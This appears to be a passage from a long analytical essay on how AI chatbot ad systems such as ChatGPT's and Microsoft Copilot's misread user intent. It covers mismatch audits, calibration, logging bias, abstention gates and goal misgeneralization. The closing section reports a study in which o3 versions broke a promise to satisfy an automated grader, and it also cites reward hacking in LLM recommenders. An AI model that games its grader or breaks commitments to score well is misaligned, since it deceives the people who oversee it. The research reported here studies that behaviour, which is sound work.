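The Stannp case also shows how the measure could miss a mismatch. If words like "mail" and "subscription" raised the similarity between Stannp's ads and the newspaper prompts above the random range, those ads counted as relevant and are not part of the 54.2 percent. Deda doesn't break the mismatches down by advertiser, so it is unclear whether this happened.

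The random pairs were also a weak baseline. SE Ranking drew them from prompts in all 20 subject areas, so about 19 in 20 of the prompts randomly paired with an ad from the pets area had nothing to do with pets. Almost any ad that mentions a pet would be closer to a pet question than those pairs were. The most frequent advertiser in pets was BestMoney, a comparison site that also led in insurance and in business. If its ads in the pets area were for pet insurance, they would suit someone asking about vet bills but be little use to someone choosing dog food, and they would probably be counted as matches in both cases. The 2.6 percent mismatch rate for pets is good evidence that the ads were about pets, but much weaker evidence that they were what the person wanted.

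A stricter test would shuffle ads only within a subject area, such as pets, to check whether each ad is closer to its own question than to others in that area. SE Ranking could run this test on the data it already has. The result would need careful interpretation, because an ad for Booking.com may suit a hundred travel questions equally well, and the test would count many of those pairings as mismatches.

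Cosine similarity reduces an ad and a question to one number, and much of that number reflects shared subject matter, a limit that shuffling would not fix. The number may change only slightly depending on whether the person wants to buy or to repair, has already bought, or is asking for somebody else. In *ChatGPT is now an ad platform*, the marketing agency Mod Op describes a question about improving employee retention that drew an ad for Jotform's employee evaluation forms. An embedding would very likely place the two close together because both concern employees, but an evaluation form is at best a small part of what keeps people in a job.

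When SE Ranking's staff reviewed ads by hand, they found more that passed the similarity check but didn't seem relevant to what the user wanted. Deda concludes that the true mismatch rate is probably somewhat higher, but doesn't estimate by how much.

The measure can also flag relevant ads. An ad that consists of a brand name and a vague slogan could score as low as a random pair even if the product is right. SE Ranking checked a sample of the flagged ads by hand, but Deda doesn't say how many were relevant, so 14.35 percent is not a strict minimum. An undercount still seems more likely. Advertisers have good reason to say what they sell, so wrongly flagged ads should be rare, but an ad with the right topic and the wrong task will almost always pass this test.

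### SE Ranking's own campaign

SE Ranking also tested ads on ChatGPT, starting in June, according to its specialist. Over about two weeks, it ran 48 ads in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They were aimed at people looking for tools to track a brand's visibility in AI answers, marketing agencies, and technical users who wanted search data. The ads were shown more than 97,000 times and received 1,263 clicks, a click-through rate of 1.30 percent. Very few clicks led to a sign-up, and the company stopped running the ads.

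Misread intent could produce this result. A student writing an essay about search engines might click the ad out of curiosity and leave. But SE Ranking's explanation is that ads reach only people on the free and cheapest plans, while its likely buyers, such as agency owners and search specialists, use AI heavily and probably pay for a plan without ads. If that is right, the system could match every ad to the right conversation and still find few customers. The company also set its bids by hand and had no conversion data inside the platform to improve delivery.

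SE Ranking can't tell from its campaign which of these explanations is right because, like any advertiser on ChatGPT, it can't see what users had asked before the 1,263 clicks on its ads.

Other advertisers have had similar trouble. The head of a Canadian agency told MediaPost (*Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing*) that he spent $415 on three campaigns, got nearly 9,000 impressions and found no interested buyers, though the test was too small to support a strong conclusion. Two executives at agencies working with the first ChatGPT advertisers told Perloff (*OpenAI's First Advertisers Can't Prove ChatGPT Ads Work*) that they hadn't been able to show any measurable business result.

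In the most recent figures, a visit from a ChatGPT ad earns a shop $0.89, against $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. Shops sell to ordinary consumers, so the absence of agency owners from the free plan doesn't explain this gap. Poor matching might explain it, but so might how early in their shopping people ask. A marketer quoted by Deda says ChatGPT users are exploring options and are not necessarily ready to buy. Ads could therefore earn less even if the system understood these users perfectly.

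### Floodlight's 550 questions

Floodlight, a company that sells advertising services, ran a smaller test. Between May 18 and June 4, 2026, it put 550 questions to a free ChatGPT account, 50 in each of 11 product categories, most of them related to babies. Star-Telegram's *The brand ChatGPT recommends is almost never the one advertising* (2026), which Floodlight produced, says the company wrote the questions the way people talk to a chatbot. One question describes six months of plantar fasciitis, a painful foot condition, and asks which sneakers to look at.

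Of the 550 questions, 464 drew no ad. Floodlight says the ads that did appear were mostly for brands unrelated to the product asked about. Questions about baby carriers drew ads for L.L. Bean and a sporting goods store, and questions about stroller wagons drew Away luggage and a baby registry. General questions about baby gear drew Choice Hotels, Nissan and *Car and Driver*.

Floodlight gives no mismatch rate, and its own numbers cast doubt on its use of "mostly" to describe the ads. Only 86 questions drew an ad. Cribs and crib mattresses account for 40 of those questions, and Floodlight says that crib and baby mattress brands had begun buying those ad spaces. The only advertiser for baby monitor questions was Nanit, which makes baby monitors. The odd placements must therefore come largely from the few dozen remaining ads. The article is also inconsistent about women's care products. It lists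 them among the categories with no ads but later says they drew ads for Instacart.

Floodlight's more useful finding may be that ChatGPT showed no ad 464 times. None appeared even when someone asked which food would suit an old Labrador with bad joints, though few questions to a chatbot signal a coming purchase more clearly. ChatGPT can evidently leave the space empty, so a Nissan ad under a question about baby gear is harder to excuse as the best match available.

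Both companies gain from their findings. SE Ranking sells a tool for tracking ads in ChatGPT and ends its study by directing readers to it. Floodlight's article urges brands to buy ads before a competitor or an unrelated company takes the space. These interests don't make the counts wrong, but they give both companies a reason to lead with the oddest examples. SE Ranking's study deserves more weight because it applies a stated rule for what counts as a mismatch to every ad, though SE Ranking hasn't published the prompts others would need to check the result.

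### An audit with simulated accounts

Academic researchers Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* on August 5, 2026. It is a sock-puppet audit, an outside test that uses simulated accounts to see what a system shows to whom. They created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, using 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations.

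Lower-income accounts were more likely to get ads. For each additional $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing one (the probability of an ad divided by the probability of no ad) were multiplied by 0.98. For a $50,000 difference, the multiplier is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36, though rounding in the 0.98 could change that figure considerably. The researchers found no significant relationship with race but warn that their sample was too small to settle the question. They can't say why income mattered, and the result doesn't show that OpenAI targets poorer people on purpose.

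The audit is better than the other two tests for finding out who sees ads. If the researchers spread the conversations evenly, each account ran each prompt about four times, which helps because the same prompt can bring up an ad one time and none the next. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026), by three of the audit's researchers, also examines who sees the ads. Communicate Online's account of the audit gives no mismatch rate, so the audit neither confirms nor contradicts SE Ranking's rate.

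It adds that the ads generally promoted an advertiser rather than a particular product. A general ad for a large retailer loosely fits many questions but is exactly right for few, which makes mismatches harder to define.

Another limit of all three tests is that they can only compare an ad with the text of a prompt, or with what most people who wrote that text would mean. They can't establish what a particular person was trying to do, because nobody at SE Ranking wanted the *Star-Ledger* and simulated accounts don't want anything. This hardly matters for "star ledger newspaper subscription", but it matters a lot for a one-word search like "watch".

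### Ads near health and politics

When OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026, it said it would keep them away from sensitive or regulated subjects, including health and politics. SE Ranking found that 28.69 percent of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT drew an ad, against 2.64 percent in AI Mode. This might suggest that OpenAI was breaking its own rules.

The rule on health had changed by July. In April, according to its ad policy changelog, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. It still excluded sensitive conversations, which under the November version include those about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. Search Engine Journal points out that the February announcement still contains the old wording, despite several updates to the page by OpenAI.

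The changelog lists no such relaxation for politics. In August the policy still kept ads out of political content, which the November version defines as advocacy, persuasion, campaigning or mobilization. A question about subscribing to a newspaper is none of these, so the 28.76 percent ad rate in news and politics doesn't show a breach either. SE Ranking's healthcare prompts were also commercial queries, not accounts of someone's illness. In a very small test, Mod Op tried five prompts about personal troubles, including grief and a recent layoff, and saw no ads.

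OpenAI also says in its policy that a final review step ensures approved ads "only appear in relevant conversations" that comply with its placement rules. This is harder to reconcile with the July results. An ad for Texas electricity isn't relevant, in any ordinary sense, to a question about a New Jersey newspaper.

### OpenAI's trust and dismissal figures

On March 26, 2026, OpenAI said its pilot had shown low dismissal rates, steadily improving ad relevance and no impact on "consumer trust metrics". It gave no numbers and didn't say how it measured trust. This statement and a mismatch rate of one in seven can both be accurate, though they seem to conflict.

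The March and July ads came from different sets of advertisers, and the March ads may have fit the questions better. In March the pilot covered only the United States, and Floodlight says an advertiser needed at least $200,000 to take part until OpenAI opened a self-service platform in May.

Even with July's ads, dismissals could have stayed low. Suppose people close 0.5 percent of the ads that match their question and 2 percent of those that don't. These rates are invented, but they make a bad ad four times as likely to be closed. With 14.35 percent of ads mismatched, the overall dismissal rate is

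0.8565 × 0.5% + 0.1435 × 2% ≈ 0.7%.

If every ad matched, it would be 0.5 percent. Either figure could fairly be called low.

A trust survey would probably detect even less. In the sock-puppet audit, about 2.8 percent of conversations contained an ad. If one in seven of those ads was off topic, a mismatched ad would appear in about one conversation in 250. This is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different prompts, but mismatches this rare are unlikely to change how people rate ChatGPT as a whole. People may also blame the advertiser, since the ad appears in a labeled card separate from the answer.

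OpenAI could settle much of this because it has the conversations, the ads and records of which ads users dismissed. It says it monitors ads through user feedback, automated metrics and "ongoing quality evaluations", but it has not published a mismatch rate. As of early December 2026, SE Ranking's July figure appears to be the latest public one.

Since then, ChatGPT's ad market has gained advertisers and expanded to more countries, which should make it more likely that a suitable ad exists for a given question. OpenAI has also made deals to fill previously unused ad space, which could raise the mismatch rate if loosely related ads appear where ChatGPT once showed none.

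## Why the system is confident when it is wrong

The ad for Texas electricity under a question about a New Jersey newspaper had the same layout as any well-chosen ad, and nothing in it showed how weak the guess behind it was. The numbers behind an ad can be misleading too, because several ordinary features of these systems produce high figures for offers that few people want.

### Scores, probabilities and tone

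"Confidence" can mean a model's score, a calibrated probability or the assured manner of an output. A score only has to rank ads, so a watch ad that scores 2.0 goes above one that scores 0.5, but neither number has a meaning on its own. People can check a probability against what happens. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that 2 percent of the ads with a 2 percent click forecast get a click. The manner of an output depends on its wording and layout, and "Track your heart on the go" reads the same whatever the probability.

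A confident manner is especially misleading in language models because they can write a fluent reason for almost any verdict. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed eight leading models pairs of chatbot answers that differed only in where an ad was placed, and asked which version was better. When the order of the two versions was swapped, even the most consistent models changed which one they preferred about a quarter of the time. The task tested ad placement rather than reading intent, and newer models may do better. Still, someone who saw only one verdict could not have told whether the model would reverse it after the swap.

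### When the system has to choose something

Suppose a system has three offers for the woman reading about her grandfather's watch: a smartwatch, a dress watch and a leather strap. A ranking model gives them scores of 2.0, 0.5 and 0. A common way to turn scores into probabilities is the softmax function, which raises e to each score and divides by the total:

P(i) = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

The three exponentials are about 7.39, 1.65 and 1, which add up to 10.04. The smartwatch therefore gets 74 percent, the dress watch 16 percent and the strap 10 percent.

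The 74 percent is the chance that she wants the smartwatch, assuming she wants exactly one of these three things. If only 5 percent of the people who read such articles want to buy anything, the chance that she wants to buy the smartwatch is 0.05 × 0.74, or 3.7 percent. Somebody who reads the 74 percent as the chance that the ad suits her would then overestimate it by a factor of 20.

Softmax also hides how poor all the offers are. If the scores were −8, −9.5 and −10, the smartwatch would still get 74 percent, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves the result unchanged. An engineer can solve this by adding "show nothing" as a fourth option. With the original scores, a score of about 5.25 for that option would give it 95 percent and leave the smartwatch with 3.7 percent. But the model can learn such a score only if its training data include cases where showing nothing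 was the right choice.

Many ad systems avoid softmax and forecast the clicks on each ad separately, so all the forecasts can be low. That helps only if the operator sets a minimum forecast for showing an ad. If the system always shows the ad with the highest forecast, it still has to choose one, just as it would with softmax.

Recommenders that generate semantic IDs, the short codes that stand for items, have the same problem at every token. The probabilities of the possible next tokens add up to one, and constrained beam search, which *LoopMemGR* (2026) uses to simulate recommendations, keeps only codes that belong to real items. Unless the builders add a code for "no item", the search returns a list of products for any history, including that of somebody who came to check a delivery date. The *RAISE* prompt similarly requires exactly three purchase motives, with no option to answer that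 there were none.

### Accurate forecasts of the wrong event

A system can also make forecasts that pass every check and still misread most people. Suppose 10 percent of the people who see a smartwatch ad want a smartwatch, and 10 percent of those click. Of the rest, 0.33 percent click, out of curiosity or by accident. The overall click-through rate is

0.10 × 10% + 0.90 × 0.33% ≈ 1.3%.

A model that forecasts a 1.3 percent chance of a click every time an ad is shown is perfectly calibrated if 1.3 percent of showings lead to clicks. An engineer who compares its forecasts with the clicks will find nothing wrong, even though nine in ten of the people who saw the ad did not want the product.

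A better ad can still lose in that case. Suppose the other 90 percent want to repair a watch. An ad for a repair kit gets clicks from 1 percent of them and from 0.33 percent of the people who want a smartwatch, so its overall click-through rate is about 0.93 percent. A system that ranks by clicks will show everybody the smartwatch ad, because the small group that wants a smartwatch clicks often enough to give that ad a higher overall rate. If the system knew each person's purpose, it would show the repair kit to nine people in ten. Under the swap test described earlier, showing those nine people the smartwatch ad is an intent-inference error each time, even though the click forecast was right.

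About 77 percent of the clicks come from people who wanted a smartwatch, so a company that surveyed the people who clicked would also conclude that its ad was well aimed.

Better inputs could let the model distinguish the two groups and forecast 10 percent for one and 0.33 percent for the other. These forecasts would also be perfectly calibrated, but far more useful. An operator therefore can't tell from calibration alone whether the system distinguishes people by what they want.

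### Logs that contain only what the system showed

Most of these models learn from logs of what people did with earlier recommendations. If the woman ignores a smartwatch ad, the log records that, but not what she would have done with an ad for a repair kit, because she never saw one.

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) shows how badly missing ratings can distort an evaluation. In its toy example, some people give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, while others do the reverse. People mostly rate films they like, so the data contain few one-star ratings. A recommender that makes its mistakes on disliked films will look good, because few of those mistakes can be checked.

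They then tried this on a set of movie ratings for which they knew every true value. They revealed about 5 percent of the ratings, in a pattern like that of real data. One set of predictions gave five stars to some films that people would have rated one star. Another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films, which is a much smaller mistake.

| Predictions | True average error | Error measured on the revealed ratings | Error after reweighting |
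|---|---|---|---|
| One-star films predicted as five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star films predicted as five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The first set was about four times worse, but it looked about 16 times better on the revealed ratings. An advertising system that recommends things people dislike could look accurate for the same reason.

The last column shows the remedy, called inverse propensity scoring. Let U be the number of people and I the number of items. Let δ be the error on one person's response to one item, and P the probability that this response gets into the data. The estimate is

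R̂ = (1 / UI) Σ δ / P,

where the sum runs over the responses in the data. A response that had a 1 in 100 chance of being recorded counts 100 times, so it stands in for the similar ones that are missing. The price is a noisier estimate, because a few rare responses can have enormous weight.

The method needs every P to be above zero. An ad system can usually record these probabilities because it chooses the ads itself. But a system that always shows its top-ranked ad gives every other ad a probability of zero, and weighting cannot recover responses to ads that were never shown. The operator must sometimes show a lower-ranked ad at random, which costs money. Even then, the corrected log only estimates how often people click, not what they are trying to do, so it would still give click rates of 1.3 percent for the smartwatch ad and 0.93 percent for the repair kit.

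The problem remains common ten years later. *MELODI* (2026) describes a ranking model that learns from what people bought among the products an earlier system showed them. The paper acknowledges that the model doesn't correct for the earlier system's choice of products and can perpetuate its biases, although a correction could be added without changing the model's architecture. According to *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026), this problem usually leads systems to overestimate how much people like popular or frequently shown items.

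Academic researchers often have even less information, because public datasets like the Amazon ones list what people interacted with but not what the site showed them. *LoopMemGR* had to train simulators to reconstruct the missing displays, and it labeled a displayed item "skipped" unless it was the next item the person interacted with. A product that someone would have loved therefore counts as rejected if they happened not to choose it next.

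Spotify has published evidence that tests on logged data can miss real differences between models. In *Causal Representation Learning for Generalisable Recommendation*, Felekis, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to choose songs, penalizing it when its description of a song contained information about which users past systems had tended to show that song to. The new model did about as well as the old one on logged data, but the team reports that it produced substantial gains in engagement in a live test with millions of listeners. They don't give a figure.

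Averages can also stay steady while a system narrows what it offers. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) describes a language-model recommender rewarded according to the scores of a collaborative filter, a model that predicts what people will choose from what similar people chose. On beauty products, the number of different items ranked first for at least one person fell from 1,317 to 837. On sports products, that number fell from 840 to 169. Yet the share of people whose next item appeared in the top ten fell only from 8.51 to 8.43 percent on beauty products. Across four setups, the hit rate fell by 9 to 56 percent for people whose next item belonged to the middle tier, so the stable average hid a loss for people with less common wants.

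### Similar subject, different purpose

Embeddings add to the false confidence because, as in SE Ranking's count, a shared subject can be enough for a high similarity. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose an embedding has only two components at right angles, t for the topic and g for the person's goal, and the topic accounts for 90 percent of its squared length. The repair article is then √0.9 t + √0.1 g. A smartwatch page has the same topic and the opposite goal, so it is √0.9 t − √0.1 g. The cosine between them is

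0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

A guide to repairing a toaster, which has the same goal but an unrelated topic, scores only 0.1. Real embeddings don't separate topic from goal so neatly, but if the topic takes up most of the space, a product with the wrong purpose can easily look like a near match. Deda suspects roughly this happened with the direct-mail ads.

Later stages may not catch the mistake. If the ranking model uses the similarity as an input, it receives the 0.8 as evidence of relevance. An operator who sees both stages favor the smartwatch may think two independent checks agree, even though the second stage's result depends partly on the first's.

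*Deep Interest Mining for Intent-Enriched Semantic IDs in Multimodal Generative Recommendation* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem on the product side. Several soccer balls may have "training" in their titles, while their pictures show that one is for children in a backyard, another for adults preparing for matches and a third for indoor futsal. Semantic IDs built from the titles can be nearly identical for these balls, and a model that works from those IDs can't recover the difference.

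Their remedy is to have a language model write down what each product might be for before the software computes the product's code. For noise-canceling headphones, it might write "frequent traveler" or "focus-oriented work style". With these descriptions and information from the pictures, the method beat its best competitor by up to 15.1 percent on one ranking measure in tests on three sets of Amazon data. But Zeng and Wang stress that the descriptions describe the product, not the person. The label "for people who repair watches" makes a screwdriver set easier to find once the system knows that somebody wants to repair a watch, but the system can't learn from the label whether a particular shopper wants to.

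### Answering instead of asking

A watch shop clerk can ask a customer, "Are you looking to fix it or replace it?" Chatbots can ask too, but they have often guessed instead. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024) used a language model to sort 600 real questions put to chatbots by how much information was missing. More than 23 percent lacked something essential. One person, for example, asked for places to park near 72nd Street without saying which city or for how long.

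The researchers then looked at how GPT-4 responded to such questions. It could answer directly, hedge by covering many possibilities, ask up to three questions, or ask a longer list. It mostly answered directly, even when essential information was missing. In a simulated test with movie recommendations, asking questions first gave users nothing useful in the first reply but led to better recommendations by the second, especially for the vaguest requests.

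The researchers suspect that training teaches chatbots to guess what people want instead of asking. Companies commonly train chatbots on the preferences of human raters, who compare single replies. Suppose an immediate answer meets two of a person's four wishes, while a question followed by an answer meets all four. A rater who sees only the first reply will prefer the immediate answer, because the question hasn't met any wishes yet. Training on many such comparisons will teach the model to guess. This is a conjecture, since the study didn't compare models trained on ratings of single replies with models trained on ratings of whole exchanges.

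GPT-4 could usually identify a vague question when asked to classify it, but it didn't use that ability when writing an answer. Telling it to consider whether it had enough information changed little. Explicitly telling it to ask about important missing factors did make it ask, though sometimes too much. So at least some of its false confidence came from failing to act on vagueness it could detect.

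The study is limited because it used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and its simulated users always answered questions truthfully and never left. Real people might find a question more annoying than a mediocre list of movies. Asking questions is hardly an option for ads at present. The model that writes ChatGPT's answer can ask what the person means, but a separate system picks the ad and has to work with what the conversation already contains.

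A language model can correctly infer what somebody wants and still make a bad recommendation. *From Understanding to Action* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the understanding-action gap. In its example, a shopper has bought a tennis racket, tennis balls and court shoes. The model may correctly infer that she is putting together a tennis kit. Both a cap and a racket bag would fit the kit, but if she prefers practical equipment to accessories, only the bag is a good suggestion. The model can explain either choice convincingly, because its general training didn't include the results of recommendations.

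The researchers, most at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, therefore separated the inferred intent from a "policy", a rule about what to favor or reject given that intent. A language model proposed several policies for each user. The team kept a policy only if it brought the predicted next item closer to the real one than the intent alone did. They then trained a small, fast recommender to reproduce both the intents and the policies.

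On Amazon beauty products, the original recommender ranked the person's next item in its top ten 6.17 percent of the time. Adding intent raised this to 6.82 percent, and adding the tested policies raised it to 7.39 percent. Intent helped most with the first token of the semantic ID, which identifies a broad region of the catalog. Policies added almost nothing there (0.01 percentage points) but added 0.37 points by the third token, which distinguishes similar products. In a seven-day live test with about 13 million users of Kuaishou's advertising system, revenue rose 4.5 percent.

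These results show that a plausible description of intent leaves out much of what a recommender needs. As in the tests of RecGPT-V2, nobody asked the users whether the descriptions were true. The offline test also forces the system to choose a product. It hides the last product a person interacted with and checks whether the system can name it, so a system that correctly showed nothing would score zero.

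### Letting the system show nothing

The most direct remedy for a forced choice is to let the system abstain when it is unsure, either by showing nothing or by asking the user. The idea dates back to at least 2008 in advertising, when *To swing or not to swing* (Broder, Ciaramita and colleagues) treated the decision not to advertise as something for a system to learn.

A simple confidence gate shows an ad only if some measure of confidence reaches a threshold. Whether raising the threshold makes the remaining ads better depends on the measure. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if, for every pair of values a < b, the cases with confidence between a and b are on average no more accurate than those at b or above. If ads with confidence between 0.6 and 0.8 are right half the time and those at 0.8 or above only 40 percent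 of the time, raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 discards the better ads.

The mathematics is simple, as Doku says, and his test of when real data meet the condition is more useful. Abstention worked well when the uncertainty came from missing data, as with a new user, but poorly when the data were plentiful and the context had changed. On movie ratings split by date, a confidence measure based on the number of past observations broke the condition three times, as often as abstaining at random. Measures that used recent behavior or disagreement among several models broke it once or twice.

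The woman with the stopped watch is reading an article about old watches that may have millions of past visits, so a measure that counts observations will be high. But the system has no sign of whether she wants to repair a watch or buy one, and more visits by other people won't provide one.

*AdsWorldEngine* (Zuo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft built and deployed in its Copilot assistant. Before the system searches for ads, an "Opportunity Gate" tries to judge from the conversation whether the moment is suitable for one. The gate combines fixed rules on matters such as privacy with a language model trained on 27,000 conversations. People labeled these conversations according to a written guideline, and GPT-5 wrote reasoning to support each label.

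In one test case for the gate, a user discussing concealer, a type of makeup, asked "Which shade fits me?" GPT-5, given a prompt describing the task, predicted that she would probably need to buy concealer and that an ad would help. A human labeler decided against an ad because the user wanted to know her shade and the assistant could tell her. A version of Microsoft's model trained only to imitate labeled examples also got this wrong, but the fully trained version got it right.

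The last stage of training used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and learns from a reward for each. The rewards treat a wrongly shown ad as worse than a missed opportunity:

| Human label | Model says "show ads" | Model says "show nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| An ad is suitable | +1 | −1 |
| An ad is unsuitable | −2 | +1 |

If p is the probability that an ad is suitable, showing it gives an average reward of p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, and showing nothing gives 1 − 2p. Showing the ad is therefore better when p is above 0.6. With equal penalties of −1, the threshold would be 0.5, so doubling the penalty for showing an unsuitable ad makes the gate only moderately more cautious.

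The usual form of the training method would have removed even that difference. It takes the gap between each answer's reward and the average for the same case, then divides it by the spread of the rewards, a step Microsoft left out. Suppose half the answers to a case are right. The rewards are 1 and −2 for an unsuitable ad, each 1.5 from their average, and 1 and −1 for a suitable ad, each 1 from theirs. Dividing by the spread turns both gaps into 1, so the model would learn equally from both kinds of mistake.

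Zuo and colleagues give the results only as changes relative to the prompted GPT-5. The full gate accepted 39.07 percent fewer of the unsuitable cases and just as many of the suitable ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of suitable cases it accepts and the share of unsuitable cases it rejects, rose by 2.51 percent. These changes, with those for the version that only imitated examples, are enough to work out the missing starting points. Let T be the share of suitable cases that GPT-5 accepted and F the share of unsuitable ones. Then

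0.3907F = 0.0251(T + 1 − F)

0.7542F − 0.1719T = −0.0409(T + 1 − F),

which gives T ≈ 0.95 and F ≈ 0.12. The same method works for a second model, which judges whether a particular ad is relevant to the conversation.

| Model | Suitable cases accepted | Unsuitable cases accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gate: prompted GPT-5 | 95% | 12% |
| Gate: imitation only | 79% | 3% |
| Gate: full training | 95% | 7% |
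| Relevance: prompted GPT-5 | 83% | 71% |
| Relevance: imitation only | 91% | 76% |
| Relevance: full training | 82% | 62% |

If these estimates are right, the gate is good but the relevance model is poor. Full training reduced its false acceptances by 12.71 percent, but the model still accepted about six in ten irrelevant ads in its test. The complete system improved relevance by about 80 percent over Microsoft's previous one, but that figure deserves some caution because it is based on the same model's scores.

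When few moments suit an ad, even a good gate's approvals are often wrong. If one conversation turn in ten suits an ad, the gate would correctly allow ads on 95 of 1,000 turns and wrongly allow them on about 63, so two in five of its approvals would be errors. With the prompted GPT-5, wrong approvals would outnumber correct ones.

The gate also learns Microsoft's idea of when an ad is suitable. In one training example, a user wants a camping resort near Newton, Massachusetts, with cabins, air conditioning and activities for teenagers. A human labeled this a search for information that should not trigger an ad. GPT-5's reasoning called the label incorrect, so the team's filter removed the example. Many people would also disagree with the label. Removing such examples makes the training data consistent, but it also removes evidence that the guideline may be wrong about what people want.

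Once the gate approves a turn, the next component must return exactly three ads, so its choice is also forced. This is odd because the paper says an irrelevant ad can be worse than an empty slot.

### What an empty space costs

Every ad that a gate withholds might have earned something. If the smartwatch ad with the 1.3 percent click-through rate appears a million times at $3 per click, the 100,000 people who want a smartwatch click 10,000 times and bring in $30,000. The other 900,000 click 2,970 times and bring in $8,910. A perfect gate would show the ad only to the first group and give up 23 percent of the revenue. A gate that separated these people as well as Microsoft's separates its test cases would show the ad about 158,000 times and earn about $29,100, a loss of 25 percent.

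Removing 84 percent of the showings would cut revenue by a quarter, and the loss would appear in the next day's figures. It might still seem a good trade. The operator could use some of the empty spaces for better-matched ads, and advertisers might pay more per click if fewer clicks came from curiosity.

The benefit is slower and harder to measure. In a survey described in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), 67 percent of users said tolerating more unwanted recommendations lowered their opinion of the recommender. Seventy percent said it led to boredom, less use and a greater likelihood of giving up on the feature. What people say they will do is often unreliable, but even if these answers are accurate, the losses could take months to appear.

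Operators tend to measure revenue and how often ads appear, as Microsoft did in a 20-day live test in Copilot. The new system raised revenue per thousand by 22 percent and ad coverage, roughly the share of occasions with an ad, by 74 percent. Users saw far more ads than before, even though Microsoft had added a gate designed to prevent unsuitable ones. This could help users if the previous system had missed many suitable moments, but Zuo and colleagues do not report data on dismissals, complaints or other user reactions that would help to decide.

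## Misgeneralization when each mistake is cheap

A model can do well in training by learning a rule that only happens to match what its builders wanted. If most people who read about watches want to buy one, then "show an ad on the same topic" and "show an ad that serves the reader's purpose" pick nearly the same ads, so the training data do little to teach the model about purposes. The two rules pick different ads when somebody reads about watches in order to repair one. Alignment researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training.

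### A coin at the end of the level

The first demonstrations came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points and is the only source of points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin. The scoring rule was correct throughout, but moving right had led to the coin in every training level, so training never distinguished the two goals.

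Their formal definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of the agent's path, τ. Let p_agt(τ) be the probability of that path if the agent is optimizing some reward, and p_dev(τ) its probability if the agent is following a fixed program with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent scores poorly in the new environment and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. An agent stuck against a wall also scores poorly, but it doesn't meet the definition because its path doesn't look like the pursuit of a goal.

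In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to any learning system. Under their definition, a model misgeneralizes when it could achieve the intended goal in a new situation but fails to, and its behavior fits some other goal. They count a model as able if a little more training or a better prompt would make it do the task well. The model need not represent a goal or want anything, so the definition can apply to software that ranks ads.

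One of their hypothetical examples resembles recommendation. An AI system learns to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always meets her friends in restaurants. Once the pandemic comes, she would rather have video calls, but the system keeps booking tables because booking a restaurant and arranging what Alice prefers had always led to the same result.

### Four explanations for one smartwatch ad

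The smartwatch ad beside the repair article could have any of these causes:

| Explanation | What happened | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | The company trained the model to get clicks, and the smartwatch gets them | A different training target |
| Lack of ability | The model can't distinguish repairers from buyers | Better information or a better model |
| Shortage of ads | Nobody is advertising repairs | A suitable ad, or an empty space |
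| Goal misgeneralization | Training rewarded serving the reader's purpose, but the model learned to match the topic | Training cases in which topic and purpose conflict |

A wrong objective is probably the most common cause. In the earlier example, the smartwatch ad got more clicks overall than the repair kit, so a model that shows everyone the smartwatch is doing what its training rewarded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the causes can also combine, when a system generalizes badly from a goal that developers specified badly.

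Most of the errors described so far therefore don't clearly qualify as goal misgeneralization, but two kinds of system could produce errors that do. The first is trained on human judgments of relevance, as Microsoft's ad gate is, but with examples in which topic and purpose nearly always agree. The second is trained on clicks from shopping pages, where ads on the same topic do well, and is then used in a chatbot, where people often want an explanation. If it keeps matching topics there and gets fewer clicks, it has failed even at the commercial goal its builders gave it.

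### Matching topics or getting clicks?

Researchers can distinguish two goals that produce the same behavior by putting them in conflict. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had no safety training followed the wishes of their developers or those of the grader, the automated process that scores their answers. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking a promise. A version from late in o3's training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an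 earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent.

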